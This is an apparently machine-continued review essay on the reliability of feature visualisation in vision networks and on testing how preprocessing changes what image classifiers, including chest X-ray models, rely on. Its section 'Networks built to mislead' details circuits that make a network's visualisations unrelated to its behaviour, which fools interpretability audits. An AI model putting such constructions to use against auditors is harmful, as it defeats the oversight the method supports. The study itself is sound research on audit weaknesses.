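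A recognisable picture can still misrepresent what a unit detects. Pictures built from the statistics of dog photographs will tend to look like dogs, including parts that aren't needed to activate the unit. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for units inside the network, where grass might appear alongside a bird's beak in the reference photographs. They reduce the problem by weighting each response by its estimated relevance to the unit. Olah and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off. Weak constraints produce pictures unlike any input the network receives in use, while strong constraints can add features that merely occur alongside whatever activates the unit.

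A single picture also doesn't show how much an input can vary and still activate a unit. The simple visualisation of one InceptionV1 unit (number 143 in the layer mixed4a) suggests the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seems to respond mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Anyone relying on the first picture would have wrongly classed the unit as a shape detector.

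Even in early layers, a single picture can show only part of what a unit responds to. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) searched for sets of images that all excite a unit but differ as much as possible. Some units in the early layers of VGG-19 responded almost equally to a pattern whatever its phase, but a single picture shows only one phase. However, requiring variety can add unrelated details to the images, such as eyes.

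### The case for reading features

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows how much a careful reading of visualisations can establish. Its visualisations show fine detail on one side and a smooth pattern on the other, and this contrast remains when the software generates varied pictures. The article then checks the interpretation against evidence that could have contradicted it.

The photographs that most strongly activate one of the units show a microphone's latticework in front of a blurred background, brushed metal beside a shiny screen, and the text of a watermark, among other things. Some contain a change of frequency but no object boundary, which is evidence against the simpler interpretation that these units detect where objects end.

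The synthetic tests rotated the border and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, so each unit's preference for one orientation doesn't depend on a particular pair of patterns.

The weights suggest that the units get their orientation by arranging unoriented texture detectors on opposite sides, rather than by combining earlier texture-contrast detectors that are already oriented. Even an earlier unit that already compares textures across a border contributes mainly as a detector of high frequencies. The incoming units that detect high frequencies also respond slightly to green and magenta, which may explain why the visualisations show those colours on the detailed side.

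The detectors are unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because similar ones appear in other architectures. The researchers also found candidate detectors for three orientations in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, so the detectors probably don't depend on ImageNet's categories.

The article goes too far in treating every pixel that differs from the starting noise as a cause of the unit's response, on the grounds that gradient ascent changed the pixel to raise that response. If the software used scaled Fourier coordinates, as this kind of visualisation usually does, it changed whole gratings rather than single pixels, so a pixel outside the unit's view can change simply because it shares a grating with pixels inside. The synthetic tests don't have this weakness.

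Together, these findings are strong evidence that the units respond to a change in spatial frequency, and the weights show that the next layer receives their signals. It is less certain that any label depends on the detectors, because the article doesn't measure accuracy with them disabled. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) acknowledges a similar gap in its team's earlier work on *Feature Visualization*, which hadn't shown how the pictured units connect to what the network does in practice.

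### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. One construction replaces a unit F, which responds to feathers, with a unit A that behaves the same way on photographs but has the visualisation of a doughnut unit, D. A small classifier E outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. With a large constant k, the rest of the circuit amounts to

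$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C$$

With k = 1,000, a photograph might give F = 8 and D = 3. E is 1 for the photograph, so B is 0, C is 8, and A is 8, as in the original network. For a synthetic picture, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a picture of a doughnut.

"Don't trust your eyes: on the (un)reliability of feature visualizations" shows that a network can be altered so that a unit's visualisation is unrelated to how the unit responds to natural images. The researchers could shuffle all the visualisations between units or make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. The method adds a classifier that distinguishes natural images from those produced during visualisation. This is easy because visualisation starts from noise, and the classifier was right on 99.49% of test images. Applying the method to every unit in the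 last layer of InceptionV1 lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The second construction adds a filter to a unit and needs no classifier. The filter's bias is so negative that no photograph activates it. If its response to photographs never exceeds 10 before the bias is added, a bias of -10 keeps its output at zero for all of them. Visualisation usually drives the response far higher. If it reaches 60, the filter contributes 50 and can determine the picture. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to make all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy.

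Ordinary training is unlikely to produce either circuit. The circuits matter most to an outside auditor, who can't rule out that a company altered its model. For everyone else, they show that pictures of a network's features can, in principle, be independent of how the network behaves on photographs.

### Do ordinary networks have the same problem?

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. For each layer, they compared the responses to photographs of a class with the responses to that class's visualisation. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the level for photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes. For example, if responses to two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, responses to a cat and an aeroplane photograph at 0.3, and responses to a cat photograph and a cat visualisation at 0.32, the visualisation scores 0.1.

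Visualisations scored around zero through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the network's responses to them were about as similar to its responses to photographs of the right class as its responses to photographs of pizzas or flowers were. Similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that these pictures don't explain how the network processes photographs.

This result is serious for pictures of whole classes, but it is less informative about edge and texture detectors because all the pictures were for units in the last layer. The researchers chose that layer because the correct class of each unit is known. A first-layer filter has no earlier layers in which processing could take a different path, and its weights can be inspected directly.

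Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical argument applies to single filters. An ideal visualisation gives the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, together with those two values. Someone who knows only the two values can guess that the unit's response to any image is halfway between them, and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the pictures guarantees a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same two pictures and values for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some image.

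Suppose a filter takes two pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and gives them weights a and 1 - a, where a is between 0 and 1. Whatever a is, two white pixels give the highest response, 1, and two black pixels give the lowest, 0. But for a white pixel followed by a black one, the filter [0.9, 0.1] gives 0.9 and [0.1, 0.9] gives 0.1. Pictures of the inputs with the highest and lowest responses therefore show the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

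What a picture shows depends on how the software limits its pixel values. If the software limits the total of the squared pixel values instead of each pixel's range, the best image for a linear filter is proportional to the filter's weights and reveals them completely. This works only for linear units. Geirhos and colleagues find that guarantees about what such pictures reveal fail even for convex functions, and hold in full only for constant functions and linear functions of a single input. If there is a known, low limit on how quickly the response can change, viewers can predict whether an image's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but they cannot predict the response accurately.

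These worst-case results cover only the two extreme images and don't show that a typical reading of a typical unit is wrong. The tuning curves in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* measure responses between the extremes, which is the information missing according to the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them. They also advise combining the visualisations with real photographs, although an adversary can manipulate the photographs too.

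### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes up this challenge with a method that starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise. It maximises

$$f(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\big\lVert h(\tau(x))-h(\tau(x_0))\big\rVert$$

where h gives the responses of a chosen layer, usually an early one, and τ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The penalty λ keeps the network's response to the new image close to its response to the photograph. Without it, the image drifts towards an ordinary visualisation.

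On a version of the same similarity test, ordinary visualisations again did badly and accentuated photographs did well. The network's responses to accentuated photographs correlated more closely with its responses to unaltered photographs of the class than the responses to unaltered photographs correlated with each other. The method has a large advantage on this test because it starts from a photograph and penalises departures from it. Geirhos and colleagues had also warned that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient.

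Accentuation can suggest why a network made a particular mistake. When the network labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, accentuation turned a wrinkled curtain in the photograph into the side of a truck. Covering the curtain and checking the label would test whether the curtain caused the mistake. The method can also add things that are not in the photograph. For example, it drew school-bus features onto an iguana that the network did not associate with school buses. The paper therefore adds a map of the regions that influenced the response.

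In one experiment, participants chose which of two images would strongly excite a unit. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with photographs that excite the unit, and 58.4% with accentuated images. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with the same table's standard errors of about 5 points, since the two kinds of explanation differ by only 2.5 points.

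### Information a network contains but doesn't use

Correctly identifying what a unit detects can mislead us about what the network will output. Hermann and colleagues froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on centre crops, then trained linear classifiers on the networks' internal responses to cue-conflict images. One classifier learned to name the shape and another the texture, each from 16 categories, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

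Both networks contained far more shape information than their own labels reflected. The classifiers recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They recovered shape with 66.2% accuracy and texture with 80.9% accuracy from the end of ResNet-50's convolutional layers. The networks' own labels matched the shape on only 19.3% of the images for AlexNet and 16.3% for ResNet-50.

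The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the linear classifiers were trained on cue-conflict images labeled by shape and the networks weren't. A classifier can also pick up information that doesn't come from ImageNet training. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much shape information comes from the architecture alone.

Shape became harder to recover from AlexNet's final layers, and from ResNet-50 after it averaged its responses over the image. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the networks' classification layers remove shape information. A simpler possible explanation for ResNet-50 is that averaging over positions discards the arrangement of parts, whatever the network has learned.

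An augmentation that raises shape bias may have taught the network new shape features, or it may only have changed how the last layers weigh features the network already had. Pictures of the early filters could look the same in both cases.

### Splitting units into cleaner features

Each picture so far shows one unit, but a unit may be the wrong thing to picture. For example, one InceptionV1 unit responds to cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units. Each feature is then a combination of several units, and each unit takes part in several features.

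Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for these combinations. An autoencoder describes the responses x of a layer at one position as a sum of learned directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, and training minimises an error of the form

$$\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

where b is a constant offset. (Gorton's version also multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.) This is close to the sparse coding that produced edge patterns from photographs in the 1990s, with a layer's responses in place of pixels.

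InceptionV1's curve detectors were a good test because earlier work had measured their responses to synthetic curves in detail and found gaps between the orientations they covered. In mixed3b, the autoencoder recovered features that closely matched the known curve detectors, plus others that filled several of the gaps and that an inventory of single units would have missed.

It also separated mixed responses. One second-layer unit that nobody had classified split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and shift-tolerant edges. A boundary detector in mixed3b that responded more strongly when one side was fur split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. So if a unit looks blurred or messy after a change in preprocessing, the cause could be a change in how several clean features share that unit.

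Gorton judged the features by their strongest examples and by photographs from ten levels of response. But Gorton presented the findings as examples and didn't systematically test how common such features are or whether later layers use them.

The penalty on strengths could be enough to make the autoencoder learn some features. Suppose one unit responds to curves that face up and another to curves that face right, and a diagonal curve excites both at 0.71. Describing the diagonal curve with those two directions adds 1.41λ to the error. A diagonal direction describes it equally well with a strength of 1 and adds only λ. The autoencoder may therefore learn a diagonal curve detector even if no later layer treats diagonal curves as a separate case.

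In one case, a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations split into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. As Gorton raised λ, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This fits the suspicion that the leftover feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also means the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, much as a visualisation depends on its coordinates.

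InceptionV1's layers from mixed3a onwards consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first analysed only one branch in each layer. Autoencoders later trained on all the branches of mixed3b together showed that many features draw on several branches. The features most concentrated in one branch, many of them curve detectors, had about 80% of their positive weight on the branch with 5-by-5 filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and also reports features spread across layers. An autoencoder trained on a single layer or branch can miss such features.

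## How can one test whether preprocessing changed what a model relies on?

One can test whether a preprocessing step changed what a network relies on by training networks with and without it, then testing them with one cue removed at a time.

### Changing the images after training

The easiest experiment is to alter the images given to an already trained network. Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, altered 13,312 web images in nine ways and measured how far each alteration moved CLIP's embedding, the list of numbers the model computes for an image. Noise moved the embeddings furthest, while mirroring, elastic distortion, and changes in brightness and contrast moved them least.

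This ranking partly reflects how strong the alterations were. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.44 to 0.88 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or at least 112 grey levels before clipping, while brightness and contrast changed by at most 20%.

Matching the strengths would make the ranking fairer, but it wouldn't show what CLIP learned from training, because the experiment had only one trained model. Noise might move the embeddings of an untrained copy furthest too. To find out whether training made CLIP tolerant of contrast changes, we'd need to run the same test on a copy trained differently.

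Switching off a preprocessing step after training can't by itself show whether the step changed what a network relies on. A network trained on normalised photographs may fail on raw ones simply because they are unfamiliar.

### An experiment on one preprocessing step

To test whether local contrast normalisation makes an ImageNet classifier rely less on texture, we could train five networks with normalisation and five without, each starting from different random weights. Both groups would have the same architecture, photographs, augmentations and number of training steps.

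The learning rate is harder to keep the same, because changing the contrast of all the images can act like changing the learning rate, especially without batch normalisation. A third group of networks could therefore train on images multiplied by a constant that gives them the same overall standard deviation as the normalised images. If this group changes as much as the normalised group, the overall scale is enough to explain the effect without evening out local contrast.

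Local contrast normalisation is nonlinear, so we can't combine it with a filter into one composite filter. Instead, we can add gratings to the original photographs, as for a Fourier heat map, and measure how much the first layer's responses change. If fine gratings have a larger effect in the networks trained on normalised images, then normalisation and the filters together pass on more fine detail. We can then give both sets of filters the same normalised images. If their responses match, the preprocessing accounts for the whole difference and training produced equivalent filters.

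Next, we suppress texture, local shape or colour in the test photographs, one at a time, and measure the loss of accuracy. If the normalised networks lose less accuracy than the others only when texture is suppressed, they rely less on texture. If they lose less whichever cue is suppressed, they are more robust in general.

However, normalisation can undo the removal of texture. Suppose a smoothing filter reduces the standard deviation of a patch of fur from 20 grey levels to 4. Local contrast normalisation with no minimum on its divisor rescales both versions to a standard deviation of 1, so any fur pattern that survives the smoothing reaches the first layer with as much contrast as the original. The normalised networks would then keep more of their accuracy and wrongly appear to rely less on texture. Replacing the fur with an unrelated texture of equal contrast avoids this problem but adds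 a conflicting cue.

These invented results show how the filters could differ while reliance stays about the same. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation across five networks.

| Invented results | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Response to fine gratings divided by response to coarse ones | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 2.4 ± 0.2 |
| Accuracy on intact photographs | 75.0% ± 0.4 | 75.2% ± 0.4 |
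| Percentage points lost without texture | 15.1 ± 1.2 | 14.6 ± 1.3 |
| Percentage points lost without local shape | 50.3 ± 1.6 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |

The filters clearly differ, but the performance lost when texture is removed differs by only 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.3 to 2.3. We could rule out a large effect of normalisation on reliance on texture, but not a difference of one point. Halving the width of the interval would take about 16 networks per group.

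**Intervening on the first layer.** If reliance does differ, we can test whether the filters are responsible by freezing a trained first layer and training new later layers on top of it. The later layers need retraining because just swapping the first layers of two trained networks would break both, since the later layers depend on each unit being in a particular place. The filters can come from either group and the new layers can train on either kind of image, which gives four combinations. If reliance depends on where the filters came from, whichever images the new layers train on, the filters are responsible for the difference. If it depends only on the images, the later layers are learning to use different cues, and the change in the filters is incidental.

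New layers can also learn to compensate for the filters they are given, as they did for random filters on CIFAR-10. Silencing units avoids this problem because it tests the network as it was originally trained. For example, we could silence the ten units that respond most to fine gratings by replacing each one's response with its average over many photographs. Suppose removing texture from the images lowers accuracy by 15 points before silencing and by only 5 afterwards. If the drop stays near 15 when we silence ten other, equally active units, the network was using the fine-detail units to detect texture. If the drop stays near 15 whichever ten we silence, the texture information can reach the later layers through other units.

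### Finding differences nobody predicted

Cue removal only tests the cues that researchers think of removing. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, compare two training recipes without choosing a cue in advance. Their method looks for differences in which training images affect a network's answers:

1. Train many networks with each recipe, each on a random half of the training images.
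2. For each test image, fit a linear model that predicts how strongly a network favours the correct class from which training images it saw. The fitted weights estimate the effect of each training image.
3. Scale each list of weights to unit length, then subtract from the first recipe's list the part that points in the same direction as the second recipe's.
4. Find the principal components of what remains, and look for a feature shared by the test images that best match each component.
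5. Add that feature to other images and measure how much it changes the networks' confidence under each recipe.

If the score for "spider" on a test photograph leads the other classes by 2.3 on average when a certain training photograph is included and by 2.1 when it isn't, that training photograph gets a weight of about 0.2. The subtraction can be illustrated with only two training photographs, whose scaled weights are [0.6, 0.8] under one recipe and [1, 0] under the other. Subtracting the part of the first vector that lies along the second leaves [0, 0.8], so the second photograph's influence is specific to the first recipe.

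This approach suits comparisons of preprocessing because its weights correspond to training photographs, so researchers don't have to match units or filters between networks. Averaging over many networks also removes most of the variation between random starts. The drawback is that many networks must be trained. Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 per recipe for their study of augmentation, although they report that a tenth as many gave similar results.

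That study compared ResNet-18s trained with and without augmentation (random crops and mirror images) on photographs of 17 kinds of animal. Average accuracy was 89% with augmentation and 81% without. ModelDiff picked out a group of spiders on webs and a group of salamanders with yellow and black spots, which suggested two features to test.

Overlaying a faint web on the test images raised average confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points for the augmented networks and 1 point for the others. Yellow polka dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 and 2 points, respectively. These are averages over 500 networks per recipe. The paper gives the web's effect on the augmented networks as 11, 13 or 15 points in different places, all far above the 1 point for the other networks.

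The polka-dot result supports Hermann and colleagues' finding that random crops favour texture, without relying on the disputed cue-conflict images. But it covers only one texture in one class, and the recipe also included mirroring. The web is part of a spider's surroundings, not its surface texture.

Adding a cue also doesn't measure reliance. Removing the webs from spider photographs would.

Optimiser settings can change what a network relies on, so the learning rate matters in an experiment on preprocessing. Shah and colleagues trained two groups of CIFAR-10 networks, one with a lower learning rate and larger batches than the other. Adding a small pattern resembling a truck's windows raised confidence in "truck" by 7 points in the group with the lower learning rate and by 2 in the other. A preprocessing step that changes the effective learning rate could produce a similar difference without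 removing or strengthening any particular cue.

### Race in chest X-rays

Many medical scanners record more levels of brightness than a screen can show, so software routinely stretches a chosen range, called a window, from black to white and clips everything outside it. With a window from 1,000 to 3,000, recorded values of 1,500 and 2,000 appear at 25% and 50% of full brightness. Narrowing the window to 1,000 to 2,000 moves them to 50% and 100%, which doubles the contrast between them. If settings differ between groups of patients, a network could use the settings as a cue.

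Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

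Obvious differences between the groups of patients explained little of the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes much of the bone density information, still left an AUC of about 0.95 for identifying Black patients. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital also performed well.

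The way a chest x-ray was taken can still affect a model's recognition of race. Lotter (2024) reports this in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, and also reports that mitigating such factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely labelling a sick patient as healthy.

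The direction from which an X-ray is taken seems to be especially important. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes it as a major contributor to race recognition in Lotter's work. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) reports that it can also act as a cue to illness, because it is closely associated with a patient's condition.

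The findings from X-rays may not apply to other kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predicting race from ultrasound videos of the heart was less accurate and didn't transfer well between institutions. The networks seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

None of this shows that a network trained to detect disease uses race in its diagnoses. In *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of Gichoya and colleagues' paper, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal responses. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. *Reading Race* concludes that such networks probably use cues to race in their decisions, but the experiment only shows that the internal responses contain information about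 race.

The information about race in a disease-detection network might not come from training on disease. Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, studied networks trained on the same samples of patients. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, race was about as easy to predict from disease-detection networks as from a network trained on ImageNet.

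### Contrast enhancement on and off

Sutariya and Petersen also ran an experiment close to the design above. For each kind of preprocessing, they trained five disease-detection networks from different random seeds on 34,400 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They tested the networks on other images from MIMIC-CXR and on images from a second collection, CheXpert. They then froze each network and trained a new layer to predict race.

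One of the preprocessing methods, contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), divides an image into tiles and spreads the brightness values in each tile more evenly between black and white. In full equalisation, if 30% of a tile's pixels have a value of 110 or less, 110 becomes 30% of full brightness. CLAHE limits this spreading to avoid amplifying noise too much, and blends the results between tiles. It was a plausible way to hide race because Burns and colleagues had found that a histogram of an X-ray's brightness values is enough to predict race.

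Of the other two methods, one cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs and the other masked everything outside the lungs. The last column of the table is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

| Preprocessing | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert | Gap between groups, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
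| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

CLAHE hardly changed the average race AUC, but the five runs with CLAHE varied widely on CheXpert. Their standard deviation was 0.024, compared with 0.004 without preprocessing. The 95% confidence interval for CLAHE's effect on CheXpert therefore extends about 0.03 either way, a margin as large as the drop from cropping. On MIMIC-CXR, the runs varied less, so the evidence for no effect is stronger.

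Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the learning of racial shortcuts. However, cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race only on CheXpert. The layer that predicted race was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the drop may only reflect poorer transfer to the new images.

The race AUC also did not track the gap in diagnosis between groups. Masking gave the lowest race AUC on CheXpert but the largest gap, while CLAHE left the race AUC unchanged and gave a smaller gap than no preprocessing. The paper reports no spread for the gaps, so these differences could be due to chance.

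Researchers could test whether a disease-detection network relies on contrast settings by showing it the same X-ray at several window settings and checking whether its diagnosis changes. Repeating the test for each racial group would show whether the settings contribute to the gap between groups.

### Training on filtered images

Another common method is to remove some of the information in the images before training and see whether a new network can still learn the task. Gichoya and colleagues did this by filtering X-rays by spatial frequency. Networks trained on only high frequencies could predict race even when the images no longer contained recognisable anatomy. Networks trained on only low frequencies also did well until the images were very blurred. High and low frequencies therefore both contain information about race, but the experiment doesn't show which frequencies a network uses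 when it has all of them.

Abdullah, Billah and colleagues (2026), in *Improving deep learning explainability by elucidating texture-based learning patterns*, tried to identify the textures that medical networks use. They trained six architectures to outline skin lesions, growths in the gut, and tumours in mammograms. They trained separate networks on the original images and on the output of each of nine filters, called Laws' masks, designed to pick out different kinds of texture. They then repeated everything with CLAHE, for a total of 360 networks.

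Of the nine masks, the "level-edge" mask, which smooths in one direction and measures change in the other, usually gave the best results. It ranked first in 17 of 18 comparisons on the original images and in 15 of 18 with CLAHE. On a scale where 1 means a perfect outline, one architecture scored 0.8895 on unfiltered images of skin lesions and 0.8892 with this mask. On gut images, another architecture's score dropped from 0.720 without the mask to 0.583 with it.

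Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on texture and that CLAHE makes this even clearer. But the three-pixel version of the level-edge mask is the Sobel filter, an edge detector. The filtered images keep a lesion's boundaries as well as its texture, and a network could outline the lesion from its boundaries alone. The results show that edge information is often nearly enough for the task, which doesn't establish what a network trained on ordinary images uses.

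The effect of CLAHE is also unclear. On unfiltered images, the score was higher with CLAHE in nine of 18 comparisons and lower in the other nine. Each combination had only one trained network, so these results cannot separate CLAHE's effect from normal variation between training runs.

Abdullah and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the internal responses of networks trained on filtered and unfiltered images. This measure is lower if two networks learn the same features in a different order. In one architecture, the three best masks for mammograms had similarities of 0.6658, 0.6653 and 0.6646. Comparing networks trained on the same unfiltered images from different random starts would show whether the random start alone could produce differences this small. Testing the networks trained on unfiltered images with images whose texture is smoothed but whose boundaries are intact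 would measure their reliance on texture more directly.
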